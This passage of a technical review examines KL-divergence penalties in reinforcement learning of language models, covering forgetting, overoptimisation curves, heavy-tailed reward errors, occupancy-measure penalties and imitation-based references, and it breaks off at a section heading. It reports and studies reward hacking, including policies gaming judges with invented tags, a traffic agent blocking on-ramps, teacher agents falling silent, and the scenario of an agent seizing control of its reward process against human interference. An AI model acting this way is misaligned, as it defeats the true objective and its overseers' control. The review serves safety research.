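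A toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests why. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the label for an image of an even digit. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially gives 59% to "4", 20% to "8", 1% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning makes the even answers the network already gives more likely. If it kept them in the same proportions, the divergence from the initial network would be only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" would be equally accurate, but the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

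Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence as the forward KL from the original model to the trained one. In the toy experiment, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on a separate clothing-recognition task with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Supervised training on the labels with the lowest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the policy it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself.

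*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own current answers rather than to the KL penalty. Supervised training substantially reduced forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when all the answers came from the initial model.

This tendency is not a guarantee. Hong and colleagues' unpenalised model did worse on general tests, but Hu and colleagues' largest model improved from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they couldn't easily train language models to convergence, so their results may not hold for very long runs.

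### Current practice

Most developers who publish their recipes for open models have moved away from the penalty for this kind of training. The recipes in the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left it out, while DeepSeek-V3.2 adjusted its strength by subject. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, GLM-5 dropped the penalty in 2026 to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Zhang and Ba, however, cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of large-scale training that still uses KL. The two accounts may differ over whether a penalty toward the policy that generated the answers counts as a KL penalty. The companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods.

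Training agents to use tools gives a different reason to control divergence, because the training can collapse. *Tmax* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter agent that works in the command line and completes 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. Training became less stable when the agent took more than 10 turns, but not when it took fewer than 5.

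In such long tasks, the more urgent problem is often divergence from the *sampling policy*, which generated the training data. Training may update the policy while an agent is still working on a task. Designers also usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a training run of GLM-5.2 in which this mismatch produced a KL divergence of about 0.013. Clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run in which the two programs matched exactly stayed stable and clipped no tokens.

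A penalty toward the starting model doesn't measure this mismatch. Newer methods instead ignore the gradient from tokens on which the training and sampling policies disagree too much. Lambert describes one, DPPO, that uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.00003, the ratio is 3, far outside the usual clipping range, although the difference is only 0.00002. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the range, although the difference is 0.15. DPPO would treat the second change as larger. Like a trust region, DPPO doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves from its starting point.

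## Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, which training optimises, while the true objective gets worse. A KL penalty usually makes it less severe by keeping the policy near behaviour that the proxy scores fairly accurately. But the penalty doesn't correct the proxy, and some policies exploit its errors while staying very close to the reference.

### Why staying close should help

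A reward model typically learns from comparisons between answers that the reference model wrote, so its scores are most reliable on answers of that kind. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can move a policy away from the answers that the data cover, towards answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are longer than people would read.

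Suppose the proxy rewards for A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2, but the true reward for C is −0.5. The reference chooses C only 5% of the time, so the proxy's error is easy to miss.

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

A moderate penalty lets the policy improve on the reference by moving from A to B, which really is better. If the penalty is weak, the policy moves on to C, and the true reward collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising.

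The penalty works here because the reference rarely chooses C. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the policy's preference between them depends only on the proxy. The policy then inherits any error in how the proxy ranks them.

Something similar happens when a checker accepts a wrong answer, because the penalised optimum keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that ordinary training can shift these odds in either direction. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, this fell to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same one, it ended at 16%, with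 a standard error of 5 points, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. Because the problems share the network's weights, accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

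They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with PPO or with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n diverges from the original model by ln n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are

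Best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

where a describes the early gain, b describes the later decline, and each method has its own values. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

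Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or needlessly strict for another.

Most of these runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but the same gold reward. The penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same gold-reward curve, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slowed the drift even without a penalty.

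Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in the gold reward, which therefore keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers. One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under their formula, covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b d ln k to the final gold reward, though they expect this to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

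*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't stop the overoptimisation.

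Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that diverges by at most K nats and learns from M comparisons can then gain at most

σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

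where p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit reflects the cost of shifting a normal distribution by m, which is m²/(2σ²) nats. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase.

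They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward reached with each proxy grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxies, √(ln M) fitted barely better than ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990) but much better than √M (0.803). The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the same budget suits a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

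### Heavy-tailed errors

In all these experiments, true reward fell only after the policy had moved some distance from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that reward hacking can also occur very close to the reference. If errors make the proxy reward *heavy-tailed* under the reference, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, with no gain in true reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

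Suppose the reference policy produces an answer with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t². Another policy can raise that probability for some large t without changing the relative probabilities of all other answers.

| Threshold t | Chance under reference | Chance under policy | Added proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | At least 10 | 0.01 |
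| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | At least 100 | 0.002 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 100,000 | At least 1,000 | 0.0002 |

In the first row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time, and the KL divergence is approximately 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001), minus a small correction. In each further row, the policy gains more proxy reward with less divergence. By contrast, raising the mean of a normally distributed reward by ten standard deviations takes 50 nats of divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, any change in it shrinks toward zero along with the divergence.

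The tilting formula also fails when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference. Its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about designs that cap the KL or hold it at a target. The policy can then raise the proxy only by using its limited divergence more efficiently, and the easiest way may be to make a rare hack more extreme.

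Errors with light tails can be much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, optimising with the penalty raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, both averages rise by 2, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 4 nats. Weakening the penalty always increases the true reward in this example, so the penalty isn't needed to protect it.

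Independence between the proxy's errors and the true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose the proxy makes large errors only on ordinary answers and scores very good and very bad ones exactly. The highest scores then come mostly from ordinary answers that the proxy overrates. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore stops improving the true reward, even though the errors have light tails and average zero.

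To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards were close to normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best they found was so unlikely under Llama that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

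This suggests that these two models don't have the heavy tails the theorem requires, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. So heavy tails probably don't explain the curves Gao and colleagues measured either. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true reward depended on each other, and that the answers the proxy overrated most were also worse than average.

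Later work gives a more detailed account of how the tails matter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which optimisation remains useful when the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds a comparable effect in bounded rewards, where how many answers score close to the maximum varies from prompt to prompt.

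### Penalising the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, a few automated cars try to improve the flow of human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A policy optimised for average speed parks cars on the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely.

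An ordinary KL penalty may not catch such behaviour because it compares only the actions in each state. Suppose the reference moves left or right with equal probability at each step and the policy moves right 51% of the time. The divergence is 0.0002 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the policy is on average 200 steps to the right of where it started, while the reference is typically about 100 steps away in either direction. The divergence for the whole episode is only 2 nats, and a proxy that rewards every step spent far to the right can easily outweigh the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a diabetes treatment simulation, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

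They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time that a policy spends in each state or takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

which grows much faster when P gives a high probability to something rare under Q. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, χ² is about 100, 10,000 and 1 million, even though the KL falls from row to row.

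The chi-squared divergence leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a residual with a standard deviation of √(1−r²). A change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the residual accounts for at most √((1−r²)χ²) of the gain in the proxy. The rest must come from the true reward:

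true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1−r²)χ²) ) / r

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With the same r and proxy gain but a χ² of 4, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

The divergence between occupancy measures can't be computed directly in a large environment, so the penalty is calculated from the output of a second network, which is trained to tell the policy's states and actions from those of the reference. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

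| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

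All of these penalties avoided the disasters that occurred without one. The ordinary KL penalty improved clearly on the reference in traffic control, slightly in the tomato task, and hardly or not at all in the two medical tasks. The tomato task is a small grid world where the robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Switching to χ² mattered most in that task, while including the states in the penalty made the most difference in glucose control. But a designer without access to the true reward would have trouble finding the best penalty strength. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a strength for the χ² penalty based on the estimated correlation, and they found that χ² and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

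They also trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Each episode is a single answer, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so this is weak evidence for switching from KL to χ² in ordinary chatbot training.

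### Stronger divergences and more cautious rewards

Huang and colleagues adapted the chi-squared divergence to learning from a fixed set of human preferences. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing each ln(π/π_ref) with

π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)

This amounts to penalising both divergences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 22,000 under KL alone, compared with on the order of 11 under both penalties.

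In the example where C's true reward is −0.5, the combined penalty at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of 49% and C 51%. The expected true reward is 0.23, compared with −0.50 under the KL penalty alone. A KL penalty with β = 1 does slightly better, at 0.28, so the combined penalty's advantage here is that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen β.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, given a number of comparisons roughly proportional to 1 + χ² for that policy. DPO's guarantees depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy under consideration, which can be a far stricter requirement. The χPO bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities that the designer doesn't know.

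*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes another family, the Rényi divergences, which replace exponential tilting with a truncated power of the reward. It shows that a fixed limit on the divergence bounds the proxy gain for a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones, but not the 1/t² example.

A different approach is to correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit leaves the policy optimising the same wrong objective over a smaller set of choices, and that improving the reward signal is more direct. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty but replace the single reward with a distribution of plausible ones. The cautious version of their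 formula scores an answer as −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the plausible rewards r. If two reward models score an answer 0 and 2, the formula gives 0.57 at β = 1. The score approaches the average, 1, as β grows, and the worst case, 0, as β shrinks. Several existing rules for combining reward models are limits or approximations of this formula. None of these rules helps when all the reward models make the same mistake.

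### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train without a reference policy. They argue that hacks tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, changes its score a lot, while the true reward should vary more smoothly. They therefore penalise the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions.

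To do this, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one setup this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

The first three rows below show how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred a model's answers to general instructions over reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with either a small language model or a fixed rule as the judge. All the trained models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

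| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
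| GSM8K, fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison. The gains were largest when a language model was the judge, because policies trained without a penalty learned to get undeservedly high scores by adding excess brackets and invented tags. Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the reference policy reduced the gradient and improved summaries in ways that lowering β alone did not, though explicit gradient regularisation usually worked better than resets.

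These models are small, and the theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models output discrete tokens. The method also does not protect against a broad, flat error. For example, a reward model that scores confident answers above accurate ones across a whole subject might have no sharp peak to avoid.

### The case for keeping KL

In the same experiments, the KL penalty improved results over no penalty in all five comparisons that used a learned reward or a language model as judge, and failed to help only with the fixed rule. Every method in the instruction tasks also used early stopping, so the penalty gave a benefit there that early stopping alone did not. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding. The two teams used different models and training algorithms, and Gao's team had warned that their result might not hold under other settings.

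Lambert's main argument for the KL penalty is its track record. Lambert says many other regularisers appear in one generation of a model and disappear in the next, because developers used them to stabilise an experiment that they could later simplify. The KL penalty is also easy to compute from probabilities that the models already produce, whereas a state-based penalty needs another network, which can make errors.

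A designer can also deal with heavy tails by bounding the reward, without changing the divergence. Kwa and colleagues accept this remedy but warn that it can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

An ordinary KL penalty is easiest to justify when the model gives a single answer, because comparing actions then covers everything the model does. Laidlaw and colleagues expect state-based penalties to matter more once language models hold long conversations or use tools, because small changes in each action can then lead to very different situations.

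## Is a model of human behaviour a safe reference?

A human reference can make an agent easier to cooperate with, and designers may hope that it also makes the agent safer. If a trusted person would never take some harmful action, any agent that might take it has an infinite reverse KL from that person's policy. But nobody can write down a person's policy, so designers have to use an imitation model trained on a sample of what the person did. The model gives some probability to actions the person would never take, so an agent can take those actions and still be close to the model.

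### The person, the model and the agent

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with coins, where heads stands for a harmful action. The person never chooses heads, but the model assigns it a probability of 0.001.

| Agent | KL(person‖model) | KL(agent‖model) | KL(agent‖person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | 0.001 | 0 | Infinite |
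| Chooses heads 1% of the time | 0.001 | 0.014 | Infinite |
| Always chooses heads | 0.001 | 6.9 | Infinite |

With an ordinary distance, two points that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. This follows from the *triangle inequality*, which KL divergence doesn't obey.

Better training doesn't easily remove the problem. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(person‖model), and giving heads a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.001 nats per decision to this divergence, so ruling heads out barely improves the objective. For a model that only has to predict, ruling it out would even be a mistake, since the loss would be infinite if the person chose heads even once.

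### New situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this gap to get almost the highest possible reward. They study an ideal imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L), so simpler explanations start with more. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

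The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction to stop imitating when some event E happens, and to pursue high reward from then on. Suppose the addition takes Δ bits. It has to describe E, the reward function, a search for a good policy and a target level of reward.
2. The modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
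3. The same holds for every program. When E first happens, the modified programs therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
4. The log-ratio between the two is then at most Δ ln 2, so an agent can switch to the reward-seeking policy at a cost of at most 0.69Δ nats.

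(The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies by it, so it states a looser bound than the proof supports.)

The bound covers the rest of the agent's life and doesn't depend on how the person behaved. If the addition took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats of KL divergence. A language model that diverges by 0.05 nats per token reaches that total in about 14,000 tokens. The agent can also imitate the model without using any of its KL budget until a suitable event occurs, and then use all of it. Under a fixed penalty instead of a budget, the agent is penalised for the switch once but keeps receiving the extra reward, so the reward outweighs the penalty if the agent runs for long enough.

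Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could take a harmful action 1% of the time, even if the reference were the real person and that person never took it. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that maximise the reward become more likely under such a limit.

### Why more data helps slowly

More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the amount of data does not appear in the bound. It matters only indirectly. As data accumulates, simple events tend to have happened already, so a new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

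For example, after a million steps, step 2²⁰ has not yet arrived, and after a trillion steps, neither has step 2⁴⁰. Writing the exponent 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit, so a million times as much data raises the KL divergence of the switch by only about 0.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

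### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy can be reached with little KL divergence from the reference policy, but not that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for that separately. An agent in the real world might get the most reward by taking control of the process that determines its reward and preventing people from interfering. If only strategies like this achieve near-maximal reward, and the agent is capable enough to find them, a safe KL limit has to be tight enough to rule them out.

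Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run. Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction, and cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalise well because they too favour short programs. But a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that searches every possible plan can be short, for example, but a language model does only limited computation per token and may be unable to represent such a search. An agent trained from that model can amplify only behaviour that a network can compute. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a particular KL budget allows in practice, though many simple behaviours remain within reach, such as repeating a phrase or saying nothing.

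### The silent teacher

To see whether a real model has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, played the student and also served as the reference. Another model scored how positive the sentiment of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

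Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it either became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

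The agents learned to send empty messages, to which the student often sent empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget on the first few messages. After that, the model assigned silence a high probability, so staying silent added little to the KL divergence. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more replies. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget for this and fell silent less reliably.

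GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7%, with margins of about 4 points. It rated the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3%.

Doubling the length of the conversations with the same total budget did not make the agents behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. A designer who monitors only the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

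The agents may have moved further from people than from the model, but this is harder to establish. A policy that always shows some behaviour can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference shows that behaviour in at least about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers in the training data fell silent that often. If they are right, the model overestimated how likely people were to fall silent. But they didn't measure this, and empty lines could be more common than they assume because web text contains blank templates and badly formatted transcripts.

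The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a language model into a simple, undesirable pattern. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence happens to be both simple and rewarding here. The conversations also didn't depend on any unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues considered the models of 2024 too weak to show the full failure, and repeating the experiment with the much stronger models of 2026 would be a better test.

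### Overconfident imitation models

The theorem assumes an imitator that remains uncertain in new situations, but many real imitation models become more certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robot controllers whose reference predicts a bell curve over actions. They found that neural networks trained on demonstrations predict increasingly narrow curves as the robot moves away from the demonstrated states, where the demonstrations provide the least information about what the expert would do.

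A gap of m between the agent's average action and the model's adds m²/(2σ²) nats to the divergence, where σ is the model's standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 therefore adds 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty then outweighs the reward and forces the agent to copy the model's guess where that guess is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the average actions of a fairly good reference the same and shrinking only its variance. This slowed or prevented learning.

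Their remedy is to replace the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its data. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. The references all had the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles of networks, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the variance from the Gaussian process, they succeeded nearly every time. The networks already had a minimum variance, so setting one was not enough. But a Gaussian process takes longer to evaluate. With 15,000 data points, it lengthened each round of training on another task from 12 to 47 seconds.

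This remedy suits a designer who wants an agent to learn quickly from a few demonstrations. It is less suitable as a safeguard, because a wide curve weakens the penalty and gives the agent the most freedom in unfamiliar situations.

### Asking for help

An imitator can also ask the person to choose when it is uncertain what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a *pessimistic* imitator that does this. It has a list of candidate models of the person, and uses each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models in use gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

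| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Candidate 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | – |
| Candidate 3 | 55% | 45% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary average | 55% | 43% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

If candidate 2 is wrong about C, the ordinary average gives C some probability that a reward-seeking agent can amplify. The pessimistic imitator does not, because an odd candidate can only lower an action's probability.

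Suppose the true model of the person is among the candidates that the imitator takes seriously. No action then has a higher probability under the imitator than under the person, so

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person)

and any KL limit that the agent meets for the imitator also holds for the person. The true model stays among the serious candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore gives the guarantee a 99% chance of holding. Cohen and colleagues recommend using this imitator as the reference, and summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

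In a toy problem, the imitator recommended restaurants on behalf of a travel agent with three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million candidate models. No client left in any of the 20 runs of 32,768 steps. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation.

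Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, by showing that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time. The bound on that sum is extremely loose. It is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the restaurant problem, which is too large to help predict when the questions will become rare. Another theorem shows that events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator, but this bound improves slowly, with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

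The guarantees depend on the true model of the person being among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The guarantees also depend on a good choice of α, which requires an estimate of w. There is no practical way to run the method with something as large as a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards a practical version, but they are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. When the candidates disagree completely, the agent may also have no permitted action and have to wait for a person.

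Another objection is that the method limits an agent to things a person might do. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argues that people can recognise a good outcome, such as curing malaria, even when it takes steps that no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach gives up the best possible performance, but expect it to allow performance somewhat beyond human level. The discussion also includes a comparison of the silent teacher to images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and a suggestion to check whether text looks normal in summary as well as token by token.

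*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes a reward-seeking agent that comes to perform at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Two later papers make asking for help look more practical in principle. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches its mentor's while the rate at which it asks questions falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Neither paper shows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator for language models. A designer can also apply pessimism to the reward model, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained this way did better without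 a KL penalty.

### Quantilisers

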